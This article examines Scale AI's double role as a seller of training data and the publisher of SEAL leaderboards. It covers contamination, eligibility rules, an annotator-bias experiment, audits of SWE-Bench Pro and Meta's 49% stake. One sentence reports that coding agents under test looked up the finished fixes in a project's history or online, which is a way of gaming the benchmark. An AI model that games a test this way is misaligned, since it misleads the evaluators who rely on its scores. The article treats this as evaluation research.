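# Scale AI as data vendor and model evaluator: the conflict-of-interest criticism

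## Scale AI's two businesses and the safeguards on its leaderboards

Scale AI is an American company that sells training data to AI developers and also tests and ranks their models. Alexandr Wang and Lucy Guo founded it in San Francisco in 2016 as a data-labelling firm. It began publishing rankings in May 2024, and some of the developers it ranks are its customers. Another tie dates from June 2025, since when Meta, one of the ranked developers, has owned 49% of Scale. Critics see a conflict of interest because Scale stands to gain from particular results, whether or not it acts on that interest. Whether Scale has a motive to tilt a ranking, whether it has a practical way to do so, and whether anyone has done so are separate questions that each need their own evidence.

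In its older business, Scale pays annotators to write, label or judge examples, mainly through two subsidiaries: Remotasks, which handles work on images and self-driving cars, and Outlier, which handles text for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers of language models use some of this material for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They also buy human judgements for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which annotators compare a model's answers and developers then train the model towards the kind the annotators preferred.

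OpenAI made Scale its preferred partner for fine-tuning GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and Meta and Microsoft have also been customers. *Scale AI publishes its first LLM Leaderboards* (SiliconANGLE, 2024), which appeared the same day as the first rankings, describes the company as a training-data provider serving OpenAI and Nvidia. The rankings included models from OpenAI and Meta.

### GSM1k and the case for secret questions

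Scale set up its Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab (SEAL) in November 2023. At the time, most benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) were public online, and developers trained their models on text scraped from the internet. Test questions, or close copies of them, ended up in the training data and inflated scores, a problem known as contamination.

In the spring of 2024, Scale's researchers tried to measure the inflation. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, started from GSM8k, a public collection of school word problems OpenAI released in 2021. They paid annotators to write new problems with the same pattern and spread of difficulty, without help from any language model. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded every problem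 where their answer differed from the intended one. The final set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems.

The comparison works only if the new GSM1k problems are no harder than the old GSM8k ones. To check, the team showed crowdworkers four old problems and one new one and asked them to find the odd one out. They picked the new one 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Another group solved an average of 4.07 old problems in fifteen minutes and 4.36 new ones. If anything, GSM1k was slightly easier, so a model that did worse on it had probably learned something specific to GSM8k.

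Some models scored up to 8% lower. The first version of the paper, which used 1,250 problems, had put the largest drop at 13%. Scores fell for Mistral and Phi models of nearly every size, but hardly at all for the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to fall further, which suggests that they had memorised questions, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Zhang and colleagues concluded that contamination was part of the explanation. They suggested that developers might also have collected training data that resembled the benchmark, or picked whichever version of a model scored best on it.

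This is a good argument for private test sets, whose questions are kept unpublished so that developers cannot train on them. The argument is weaker for the models at the top of a leaderboard, because their scores had little inflation to remove. The researchers also could not keep the questions entirely secret, because testing a proprietary model meant sending them through the developer's API, the interface that lets outside programs query a model on the developer's servers. They believed that developers typically do not train on such traffic, but they kept a few problems in reserve in case one did. They also promised to publish the whole set by the end of 2025, and it is now on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as Scale AI's *gsm1k*.

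### From four leaderboards to Scale Labs

GSM1k became the mathematics test in the first SEAL leaderboards, which Scale released on 29 May 2024 alongside tests of coding, instruction following and Spanish. *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*, a DeepLearning.AI news article, described the procedure. Scale tested 11 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI on private sets of roughly 1,000 prompts. Outside mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, two models answered the same prompts, 50 at a time, and annotators judged which answer was better and by how much. Scale turned the results into a variant of the Elo rating, which is computed from pairwise wins and losses. A larger gap between two models' ratings means a higher expected win rate for the higher-rated model.

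OpenAI's models came first or joint first in three of the four rankings. In coding, SiliconANGLE reported 1155 points for GPT-4 Turbo Preview, 1144 for GPT-4o and 1112 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Scale treated all three as tied for first. On the standard Elo formula, GPT-4 Turbo Preview's 43-point lead over Gemini 1.5 Pro means winning about 56% of comparisons. In mathematics, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus led by 95.19 to 95.10. A customer could top the table because of favouritism or because it had the best models, and one cannot tell which from the scores.

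Scale added 15 benchmarks to SEAL in 2025 and ended the year by giving awards to models it ranked, according to Liu (2025) in *Introducing the 2025 SEAL Models of the Year Awards*. In September 2025 it also opened SEAL Showdown, which ranks models by users' votes (Bloomberg, *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025). SEAL became part of a larger research division, Scale Labs, in March 2026. The division's newest test, RSI Bench, measures whether AI agents can improve AI systems, and it still scores the agents on hidden tests (Yi and Gosai, *Introducing RSI Bench*, 2 December 2026).

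### The stated safeguards

Scale listed its safeguards in the launch announcement, *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024). It called itself a third-party evaluator and promised rankings that "can't be gamed", meaning by developers. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, made a similar point in the announcement, saying that because companies have an incentive to game leaderboards, outside organisations should assess them with private tests. The announcement does not mention that the outside organisation might itself favour one company, and most of the safeguards make sense only in light of that omission.

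Keeping the prompts unpublished stops developers from downloading the questions and training on them. It does nothing to prevent partiality by Scale, and arguably makes it harder to detect, because outsiders cannot look for questions that happen to suit one model or rerun the test and compare results. *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests* made the milder point that private benchmarks lack the transparency of open ones, and suggested using a mixture. Secrecy also means that only Scale, which sells training data, has seen every question. Scale AI did not commit in the announcement to keeping the people who write test prompts apart from the people who produce data for customers.

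The eligibility rule addresses the leak that Zhang and colleagues had encountered. By default, Scale admits a model to a leaderboard only the first time its developer has any model run on the prompts. Suppose a developer releases Model A in June and Model B in October. In June, Scale ranks Model A after sending it coding prompts through the developer's API, so the developer's logs may now contain every prompt. Model B is ineligible in October, even though it has never been run on the test, because the rule applies to the developer. Scale can write new prompts and test Model B on them, leave it out, or make an exception for "major launches" where it thinks the risk of overfitting (tuning to the test itself) is low. Under the exception, Model B appears in grey with a warning. If both models had been ready in June, Scale could have ranked them in the same round, as it apparently did with GPT-4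 Turbo and GPT-4o.

This is a sensible and fairly strict guard against cheating by developers. But Scale alone decides which launches are major, which risks are low and when to refresh the prompts, so the exception relies on the judgment of the company whose impartiality is in question. Scale could use this discretion to help a customer, though nothing in the announcement indicates that it has.

Scale also vetted its graders through interviews and trial tasks with known answers. This checks their competence and makes scores more accurate for everyone, but it does not prevent developers from cheating. Nor does it show whether a qualified grader has also been paid to write training data for one of the models being tested. This annotator overlap is the central concern of the main published critique. Scale has since changed how it grades. On its current site, Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*, the company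 says that people design the tests and set the criteria, while language models do the scoring at scale.

Scale's published methods let readers criticize its choices, such as having coding graders consider correctness, efficiency and readability. But without the prompts and the models' answers, readers cannot check whether the graders applied those criteria evenly. The funding is also only a partial safeguard. Scale AI stated that it paid for and developed the leaderboards itself, which rules out the most blatant conflict, a developer paying for its place, but Scale still earns part of its revenue from the developers it ranks.

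Outside review is the remaining measure, and the only one that could have dealt with partiality directly. A reviewer with access to the prompts and the raw judgements could test whether customers' models did better than they should have. Scale wrote twice in the announcement that it planned to work with trusted third parties on this. But it named no reviewer in Liu (2026), *Introducing Scale Labs*, and names none on the current leaderboards page, so there is no good reason to count the plan as a working safeguard.

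### What changed when some of the questions became public

On an older version of the *Leaderboards* page, Scale promised "Expert-Driven Private Evaluations". Scale Labs now describes a combination of private datasets and open-source ones. The clearest case is SWE-Bench Pro, a test in which an AI agent must fix a bug or add a feature in a real body of software. As set out in Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, it has 1,865 tasks in three parts:

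- 731 public tasks, from open-source projects whose licences discourage commercial reuse;
- 276 private tasks, from the unpublished code of 18 startups, with a leaderboard of their own;
- 858 held-out tasks, from other open-source projects, whose results Scale keeps for internal analysis.

Scale Labs' eligibility rule makes no separate provision for open data. It still requires that a model appear only "the FIRST TIME when an organization encounters the prompts". That can hardly apply to the 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that anyone may download, and the SWE-Bench Pro ranking lists Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 together. Grey shading also has a different meaning in that ranking, where it marks runs with a capped budget and a limit of 50 turns. The same eligibility rule covers MCP Atlas, a test of how well models use outside tools, which Scale has also partly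 opened. Another ranking on the site, for restructuring code, lists both Anthropic's Fable-5 and its successor, Fable-5.1. Scale may have refreshed those tasks or ranked the newer model as an exception, but it gives no reason on the main page.

The original protection against developers has mostly gone for the public tasks, but the private and held-out tasks retain some of it. When the test was new, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the private ones, while GPT-5 solved 23.1% and 14.9%. These gaps could reflect contamination or just harder code in the private tasks. Comparing the public tasks with the held-out ones would be better because both come from the same kind of source, but only Scale can run that comparison.

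In exchange, outsiders can check Scale's work. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety ran the public tasks again, using the same setup for every model, and compared its results with the developers' own. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, where Anthropic had reported 53.4%. GPT-5.4, run with OpenAI's Codex software, scored 54.7%, where OpenAI had reported 57.7%. The Center also caught agents looking up the finished fix in the project's history or online, and blocked both routes. The Center and Scale built the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam together, but anyone with enough computing power could repeat the Center's tests.

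OpenAI's check of SWE-Bench Pro was harsher. In February 2026, *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* had recommended it as the replacement for an older coding test. OpenAI then audited the public tasks and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspect tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the public set, while a parallel review by AI agents under human supervision found 200. Many of the tests required details that the instructions had never mentioned, so they failed good solutions. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Scale released a second version in September 2026 and conceded on Scale Labs' *Blog* that benchmarks built this way "have real limitations".

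OpenAI did not claim that these errors favoured anyone. But OpenAI, a ranked developer, needed full access to the questions to document them, and the benchmark had already passed Scale's own human checks. If a private SEAL test had the same defects, or favoured one developer, it is hard to see who outside Scale would notice. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues for a norm of "no leaderboard without an audit trail", which would include published audit results, checks for leaked questions and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. A test's owner can meet most of this standard without publishing all of the private material, but someone else has to see that material.

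### Who relies on the tests

Liu writes that leading laboratories cite SEAL benchmarks in their system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and risks. This is Scale's own account, but figures that the Center for AI Safety collected confirm that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported scores on SWE-Bench Pro.

Governments have also come to rely on Scale. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology, took the company on as a third-party evaluator. The institute's successor is called CAISSI. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) presents the first benchmark from the agreement, which tests whether models give dangerous help with chemistry. Government specialists advised on its scope and question types.

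Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Scale released a test of legal reasoning in November 2026. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 1,100 questions written by qualified lawyers, 760 of which leave out a fact that the model must ask for. Each of those 760 also has a version that includes the fact, which brings the total to 1,860 scenarios. Of the 19 models tested, the best met 69.8% of the mandatory criteria without web search. Three AI models judge the answers, and Scale plans to release some of the questions. An official who reads such results has no stake in which developer wins, but any bias in the test would carry over into the official's conclusions.

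### Scale Evaluation and the sale of improvements

When Scale AI announced the leaderboards in May 2024, it also announced the general availability of Scale Evaluation, a platform that developers and other organisations can use to examine their models' weaknesses. Some later accounts date the product to April 2025, which probably refers to a new version.

On its product page, Scale AI offers custom tests aimed at particular concerns about a model, "enabling precise improvements via new training data", which Scale sells. It is not improper for a company to find a fault and offer to fix it, but Scale also publishes rankings of its customers' models, which is unusual for a company in that position.

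In an April 2026 experiment, researchers at Scale Labs trained Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, on 3,000 samples from Scale's own tool-use dataset and reported a significant improvement on MCP Atlas. Much of that improvement may be real skill, since training on tool use should make a model better at it, and a single experiment on a small model does not show what any customer has bought or gained. But it does mean that a developer could plausibly climb one of Scale's rankings by training on Scale's data, even without leaked questions or a biased grader. Zhang and colleagues had raised much the same possibility about GSM8k when they suggested that developers were collecting data similar to the benchmark. The eligibility rule does not cover this case because it applies only to exposure to the prompts themselves.

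## The published critique and its experiment on annotator bias

Scale's safeguards mostly target developers who might cheat, but Hritik Bansal of the University of California, Los Angeles, and Pratyush Maini of Carnegie Mellon University examined the evaluator. They posted their argument online as *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2024) six months after the SEAL launch, and the paper followed in March (Bansal and Maini, 2025). Maini also works at DatologyAI, a start-up that curates training data, so one of the two critics works in a related business.

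They accept that private tests help against contamination, but they object that a company that both sells training data and runs the test can skew the ranking, sometimes without anyone there intending to.

### Money, prompts and annotators

The most obvious reason to skew a ranking is money. Scale listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while it was ranking their models. Bansal and Maini argue that a company in this position has a reason to build tests around a client's strengths, and that clients have a reason to spend more in the hope of a better ranking. Smaller developers would lose out because they cannot spend as much. Deliberately favoring a client would be bad faith, but a test designer who knows which skills a large customer is working on might also sincerely come to think that those skills matter most.

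Prompt overlap means that the questions in a test are the same as, or very similar to, tasks in the training data the company sells. Suppose Scale's annotators write 5,000 coding exercises for a customer and later write 1,000 coding prompts for a leaderboard. Even if no question appears in both sets, the same kinds of bug and the same way of phrasing a request may be common in both, so the customer's model would have trained on tasks similar to those in the test. Giving the customer the real questions would be bad faith, but this resemblance could arise by accident.

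Bansal and Maini cite Google's Gemma models as evidence that inside knowledge of a test gives developers an advantage. Google trained the models on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous models, to raise their ratings there. Bansal and Maini acknowledge that the example is imperfect because Chatbot Arena's operator was mainly an evaluator, not a data vendor. Scale's own researchers later provided a closer example when they found that a small Qwen model scored higher on MCP Atlas after training on Scale's tool-use data.

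Of these problems, Bansal and Maini tested annotator overlap, where the same pool of people produces a model's training data and judges models. People who spend months writing answers develop a view of what a good answer looks like, perhaps that it should be short or have plenty of headings. When a customer trains its model on their work, the model learns the same style. If those annotators later compare it with a rival, they may prefer the model whose answers resemble their own. Hiding the models' names does not prevent this, because the annotators are responding to the style. Nobody has to act in bad faith or even notice, so this is the hardest of the problems to rule out by trusting Scale's intentions.

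### The experiment

Bansal and Maini imagined two companies, Alpha and Beta, that each sold training data and ran a leaderboard. They assumed that both were honest and gave customers no inside information about the tests. GPT-4o stood in for all of Alpha's human workers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for all of Beta's. The two models had almost the same rating on Chatbot Arena, so Bansal and Maini treated them as equally competent.

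GPT-4o and Claude first answered the same 10,000 instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Bansal and Maini then fine-tuned two copies of a small open model from Mistral, model A on GPT-4o's answers and model B on Claude's. Both copies answered 805 new queries from another public collection, AlpacaEval. Finally, GPT-4o and Claude each chose the better answer in every pair.

| Judge | Votes for model A (taught by GPT-4o) | Votes for model B (taught by Claude) | Elo of model A | Elo of model B |
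|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.68%) | 396 (49.32%) | 1003 | 996 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.10%) | 489 (60.90%) | 959 | 1040 |

Each judge's votes add up to 803, so two queries apparently produced no usable verdict.

To measure what they call self-bias, Bansal and Maini take the votes a model received from its own teacher, subtract the votes it received from the other judge, and divide by the sum of the two:

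- GPT-4o: (407 − 314) / (407 + 314) = 93 / 721 = 12.90%
- Claude: (489 − 396) / (489 + 396) = 93 / 885 = 10.51%

The two percentages differ only because their denominators differ, so the gap is not evidence about the judges. The critique suggests that the gap reflects the judges' different tendencies, but both judges cast 803 votes, so every vote that model A loses when the judge changes goes to model B, and the numerator is 93 in both cases. Claude's percentage is lower because model B got more votes overall, which makes the denominator larger. It is simpler to say that changing the judge moved 93 of the 803 votes, or 11.6 percentage points.

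Switching the judge from GPT-4o to Claude moved each model's Elo rating by 44 points: model A fell from 1003 to 959, and model B rose from 996 to 1040. A led by 7 points under GPT-4o and trailed by 81 under Claude, a swing of 88. Bansal and Maini remark that a difference of 44 points on Chatbot Arena brings "significant bragging rights", which makes it easy to mistake 44 points for the gap between the two models. In Scale's 2024 coding ranking, 43 points separated first from third, and Scale treated those models as tied. An 88-point swing in a real leaderboard could easily change who comes first.

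### From two language models to Scale's workforce

GPT-4o's count of 407 out of 803 was close to an even split. A fair coin tossed 803 times would land heads between about 374 and 429 times in 95% of attempts, so GPT-4o's result alone shows no detectable preference for the model it had taught. Claude's 489 votes for model B are far outside that range. The difference between the two judges is also too large to put down to chance, and it goes in the direction that Bansal and Maini predicted.

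The experiment lacks a neutral judge. If model B is better and deserves 61% of the votes, then Claude was fair and GPT-4o favoured the model trained on its own data by nearly 12 points. If the two models are equally good, GPT-4o was fair and Claude was biased. A panel of people who had written none of the training data could have helped to decide between these readings. Without one, we know that the ranking depended on the judge, but not which ranking was right. The experiment also used only one pair of judges. If GPT-4o and Claude had different preferences unrelated to the training, there was still an even chance that each would rate the model trained on its own data higher than the other judge did.

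Applying the GPT-4o result to Scale's annotators is a bigger step. Bansal and Maini used no SEAL prompts, grades or answers. In their experiment, a single writer produced all of a model's fine-tuning answers and then cast every vote as its judge. Scale employs many people with different tastes, its graders and data writers may overlap only in part, and a large developer can mix Scale's data with material from elsewhere. Each of these differences should weaken the effect. Language models may also be unusually biased judges. Bansal and Maini cite research by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, who found that they recognise and favour their own writing.

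On the other hand, Scale recruits, tests and instructs its annotators. People who follow the same instructions for months may develop a shared style, which could affect grading even when the graders didn't write the data. So I would not use the 11.6 points to predict the effect at Scale in either direction.

### Which SEAL rankings depend on taste

Annotator overlap matters only where taste affects the score, which in May 2024 meant every SEAL ranking except mathematics. According to *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*, annotators for instruction following compared poems, stories and social media posts on 12 criteria, and those for Spanish used 16, including style.

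Many of the current rankings depend less on graders' preferences. For SWE-Bench Pro, Scale Labs runs tests on a model's solution, so no grader chooses the answer they like best. Each task is based on a real change to a program, and the solution has to pass the tests that failed before the change and passed after it, along with tests that should pass throughout. The tests can be badly made, as OpenAI's audit found, and prompt overlap could still help a customer's model.

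The Professional Reasoning Benchmark, which covers law and finance, is somewhere in between. Scale Labs had 182 professionals write 10 to 30 weighted criteria for each task, and OpenAI's o4-mini checks each answer against them. o4-mini agreed with human experts 80.2% of the time, about as often as two experts agreed (79.6%). Human taste affects the scores through the criteria the experts write. If the same experts also wrote training data for a customer, that customer's model might have learned to include the points they reward.

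Using a language model as the judge also makes Bansal and Maini's experiment more relevant in one respect, because the judge might give higher scores to a model trained on o4-mini's answers or similar ones. Checking one criterion at a time leaves less room for this bias than choosing a favourite answer. OpenAI's models don't obviously benefit either, since 18 models score above the best of them in the legal ranking. They might have done even worse under another judge, but outsiders can test that because *PRBench* (2025), the paper on the benchmark, came with all 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria.

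When grouping Scale's tests for the 2025 awards, Liu classed only SEAL Showdown as a measure of preference. It is also the clearest real case of possible annotator overlap, since Scale AI said at the showdown's launch that the voters are contributors on Outlier, the subsidiary that produces text training data.

### The replies on Scale's behalf

One reply is that Scale sells to rivals, including Meta and OpenAI. If Scale tilted a ranking towards OpenAI and Meta found out, Scale could lose Meta's business. This is a good reason to doubt that Scale crudely favours one large customer over another. But a developer that buys nothing from Scale has less protection, and customers who spend much less than others have less power to punish Scale.

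Scale also has a reputation to protect. Truong, Wang and colleagues note in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that an evaluator's credibility depends on its fairness and the quality of its tests. But customers and readers can punish only the bias they detect, and private prompts make bias hard to detect. Neither reply does much to address annotator overlap, which Scale itself might not notice.

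Scale's launch announcement also included two endorsements. One was from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who became an adviser to Scale less than six months later. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, reported that he would receive $12 a year and no equity, so the financial interest is negligible. The working relationship is more significant, because Hendrycks said in November 2024 that he and Scale had been collaborating on research and evaluation for the past year, so they were probably already doing so when he endorsed the leaderboards. He was also advising xAI, whose Grok models Scale now ranks, for $1 a year.

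The other endorser, Craig Martell, called Scale "an independent, third-party" that government and the public needed. Scale AI identified him as the Pentagon's former chief digital and artificial intelligence officer. It did not mention that his office had hired Scale in February 2024, on a one-year contract, to develop ways of testing language models, which DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon’s path for testing and evaluating large language models* (2024) had already reported. Martell was still in charge a month later, when he submitted a statement to Congress (Martell (2024), *Statement for the Record*). On 13 May, 16 days before the endorsement appeared, the data-security company Cohesity announced him as its chief technology officer (Cohesity (2024)). He was therefore a recent customer who knew Scale's work first-hand but also had some reason to defend his office's choice.

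Still, no published evidence shows that Scale's business ties altered a SEAL ranking. Bansal and Maini write in the caption to their diagram of the problem, "We don't see this effect in the current SEAL rankings." They give no analysis to support this, and they could not have checked thoroughly without the private prompts, but it is a notable concession from Scale's main critics. Later work has sometimes made stronger claims than the evidence supports. For example, Truong and colleagues write that Scale's dual role "compromises test validation", citing only Bansal and Maini.

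Scale could use its own records to check whether annotator overlap affects any ranking with human graders. It could remove the grades given by people who had written training data for one of the ranked developers and see whether the order changed.

### Private questions and public design

Truong and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, compared SEAL with the SAT, the US government's Face Recognition Vendor Test, Chatbot Arena and Stanford's HELM. They distinguish a test's content (which includes the questions, answer key and scoring rules) from its design (what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does). They rate SEAL high on secrecy of content, low to moderate on openness of design, and moderate on trust, because a company with commercial interests runs it.

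The critics propose keeping a test's content private but making its design public. They cite the SAT as a model, since the College Board guards its live questions but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. For SEAL, this would mean explaining in much more detail what each test measures and why the scores are credible, without releasing the prompts.

This would be an improvement, but their own ratings suggest that it would not settle the conflict of interest. The face recognition test gets only a moderate rating for openness of design but a high one for trust, because the government agency that runs it has no commercial stake in the result. Public design would expose annotator overlap only if Scale also disclosed who the graders were and what else they had worked on. Truong and colleagues defend secrecy with economic models in which the developer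 tries to game the test and the evaluator sets the rules. These models do not cover an evaluator that favours one developer. Truong and colleagues also count endorsements from government and AI safety experts in SEAL's favour, without discussing the endorsers' ties to Scale.

### Separation and disclosure

To address the conflict more directly, Bansal and Maini suggest borrowing the internal barriers that financial firms use to keep one division's information and interests away from another. At Scale, a barrier between sales staff and test designers would help against favouritism and prompt overlap. Preventing annotator overlap would also require separate pools of workers for training data and for grading. In their conclusion, Bansal and Maini go further and call for separating the organisations that help train models from those that evaluate them, so Scale could not do both.

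They also recommend using diverse and independent judges. Their results give a rough idea of how much this helps. If we pool the votes of GPT-4o and Claude, model B wins by 55% to 45%, about halfway between the two judges' separate results. Pooling reduces the effect of each judge's bias, but the average may still be wrong.

The easiest remedy is a "Financial Incentive Statement", in which an evaluator declares its business ties to the developers it ranks. A useful statement from Scale would list the ranked developers that buy its data and their approximate spending. Scale's launch announcement did not identify which ranked developers were customers.

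Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) give an example of such a disclosure in *IB²*. All three work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, and they tested 11 systems from other companies, including competitors, on private questions. They state that Iterate.ai paid the full $245.99 cost of running the models and that no vendor gave them credits, discounts or early access. They left out Iterate's own products but do not claim this removes the conflict, because they had built the test around those products. They also admit that readers cannot check a private set of questions, and cite Bansal and Maini on the risks.

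Stenstrom and colleagues nevertheless name SEAL as a precedent for credible private evaluation and say it discloses more than their own benchmark does. That may be true of SEAL's methods and sample questions, but their statement is much more informative about commercial ties than Scale's launch announcement.

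## Meta's stake in Scale and the rules on who may own an evaluator

Scale's largest tie to a developer it ranks is Meta's ownership stake. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company, and Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder and chief executive, left to lead Meta's AI work. The price valued Scale at $29 billion, about twice its earlier valuation. Meta's shares carry no votes, and Scale was to remain an independent company. Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer, replaced Wang as chief executive, and Francis deSouza took over the role in July 2026.

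### Why customers pulled back

Google, Scale's largest customer, spent about $150 million with the company in 2024, roughly 17% of Scale's revenue. It had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025, according to Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters story that is also the source for the 2024 figures. In the week of the deal, Google was talking to Scale's competitors about moving much of that work. Reuters' sources also said that Microsoft was backing away and that xAI wanted to leave.

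Whether OpenAI left because of Meta is less clear. Its finance chief said right after the deal that OpenAI intended to keep working with Scale, but within days a spokesperson confirmed that it was phasing the work out. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reported OpenAI's explanation that it had started winding down the work before Meta invested, because it needed more specialised data than Scale could provide.

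Developers often give Scale proprietary data and prototypes to work on, and five sources told Reuters that Meta's rivals feared exposing their research priorities and plans. Scale responded that it was committed to protecting customer data. Neither news story mentions any complaint about the leaderboards. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro eight months after the deal, and later objected to broken tasks, not bias. A company can refuse to show Scale its prototypes and still accept Scale's scores, so the departures are poor evidence that developers distrusted the rankings.

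### From customer to shareholder

A customer such as Google has influence over Scale because it can take its business elsewhere. Meta lacks that influence as a shareholder because it has already paid for its shares, and it cannot vote out managers who publish a bad score. These facts limit Meta's power, but its stake cost about 70 times what Google had planned to spend in 2025, and Meta has also been a customer. Scale employees who worked under Wang may now be ranking their former boss's models, and they might want to please Meta without being told to.

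Meta gains when its models rank highly, but it also has billions of dollars invested in Scale, whose value depends partly on its reputation. Rigged rankings would hurt both companies, but only if someone outside them found out.

The departures also weaken the argument that Scale stays honest because it sells to rivals. Once Google has moved its contracts, it can no longer punish Scale by moving them. If Meta still buys Scale's training data while Google and OpenAI do not, any benefit from prompt overlap would go to Meta.

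### Who ran Muse Spark's scores

In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first major model from Wang's division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta promoted it with scores on public benchmarks, some of which Scale had made or helped make. Readers had particular reason to ask who had run the tests because, according to Fortune (2026), Meta had admitted using specialised, unreleased versions of its previous model, Llama 4, to raise its published scores.

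Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* covers the April model, and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) covers the update that followed in July. Together they give the origin of each score:

| Test | Who made it | Who ran Meta's model | Where rivals' scores came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, April and July | Scale and the Center for AI Safety | Meta | The developers' own reports or Meta's runs |
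| SWE-Bench Pro, April | Scale | Meta | The developers' own reports, or Meta's runs where there were none |
| SWE-Bench Pro, July | Scale | Scale | The developers' own reports |
| MCP Atlas, July | Scale | Scale | Scale |
| FORTRESS (private questions), July | Scale | Scale | Scale |
| SAVE-Bench Multi-Turn, July | Meta and Scale | Meta | Meta |

Between April and July, Meta handed its SWE-Bench Pro testing over to Scale. Outside testing usually makes a score more credible because the developer no longer grades its own model, but it helps less here because Meta owns 49% of Scale.

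The July comparison on SWE-Bench Pro also mixes different setups. Scale ran Muse Spark 1.1 with a simple public program called mini-swe-agent, while the other developers chose their own setups. The Center for AI Safety's rerun differed from the developers' figures by about three points in either direction, so small gaps between Meta and its rivals mean little. The mix of setups does not obviously help Meta. Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, noted that Meta did not say how the model compared with the newest ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.

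FORTRESS tests whether a model resists attempts to extract dangerous help. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had an average risk score of 12.3%, where lower is better, against 16.3% for GPT-5.5 and 18.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. Meta presents this result under the heading "Third-Party Red Teaming", and elsewhere refers to "independent third-party assessments". The FORTRESS passage does not mention that Meta owns nearly half of Scale, the third party in question. Meta should have disclosed its stake there, whether or not the score is right.

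SAVE-Bench Multi-Turn tests whether a coding agent warns its user about hidden risks. Meta and Scale adapted its 23 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 35.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 26.3%, with overlapping confidence intervals, and Meta describes the test as still under development. Meta had also used PropensityBench, which Scale co-produced, to check the safety of the first Muse Spark, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*. Meta is designing tests with an evaluator it partly owns, which goes further than the normal research practice of sharing tests.

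### The lead on MCP Atlas

MCP Atlas, the tool-use test, gives Scale the most control, because Scale wrote the tasks, ran the models and published the ranking. On each of the 1,000 tasks, a language model checks whether the tested model's reply includes every claim in the correct answer, and gives half marks for claims that are partly correct. The tested model passes a task if it earns at least 75% of the marks.

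Scale Labs changed the method in April 2026, the month Muse Spark came out. It upgraded the judge, allowed retries after temporary tool errors, and replaced the limit of 20 turns with a limit of 100 tool calls. Nothing published connects the change to Meta, though the timing looks awkward. Scale rescored every model on the ranking, and Meta's rivals gained too. Claude Opus 4.5, which had led with 62.3%, now has 69.8%. Scale reasonably explains that a limit on turns treats models differently, because some make several tool calls in one turn and others make them one at a time.

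Half of the tasks are public, which allows a rough check. Scale Labs gives each model's score on all 1,000 tasks and on the 500 public ones, and from those two figures one can work out the score on the private half:

| Model | Public half | Private half |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 82.4% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.8% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.4% | 71.2% |
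| Kimi K2.5 | 64.0% | 64.8% |

Muse Spark leads Claude Opus 4.7 by 1.6 points on tasks that outsiders can rerun and by 4.6 points on tasks that only Scale holds. Of the 20 models with scores on both sets, 18 scored at least two points lower on the tasks only Scale holds. The exceptions are Muse Spark and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

One would expect this pattern if Meta had seen the private tasks, but also if the other developers had trained on the public tasks and Meta had not. Chance could also account for much of it, since a score based on 500 tasks can easily be off by three points. Kimi K2.5 shows the same pattern without Meta's connection to Scale. The figures therefore justify only letting an outsider rerun the private half.

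By late October 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led with 88.1%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 87.2%. Scale ranks a model below another only when its confidence interval lies wholly below the other's, and by that rule five models shared first place. Muse Spark 1.1 had a larger lead over slightly older models, beating Claude Fable 5 by about five points and Claude Opus 4.8 by about six.

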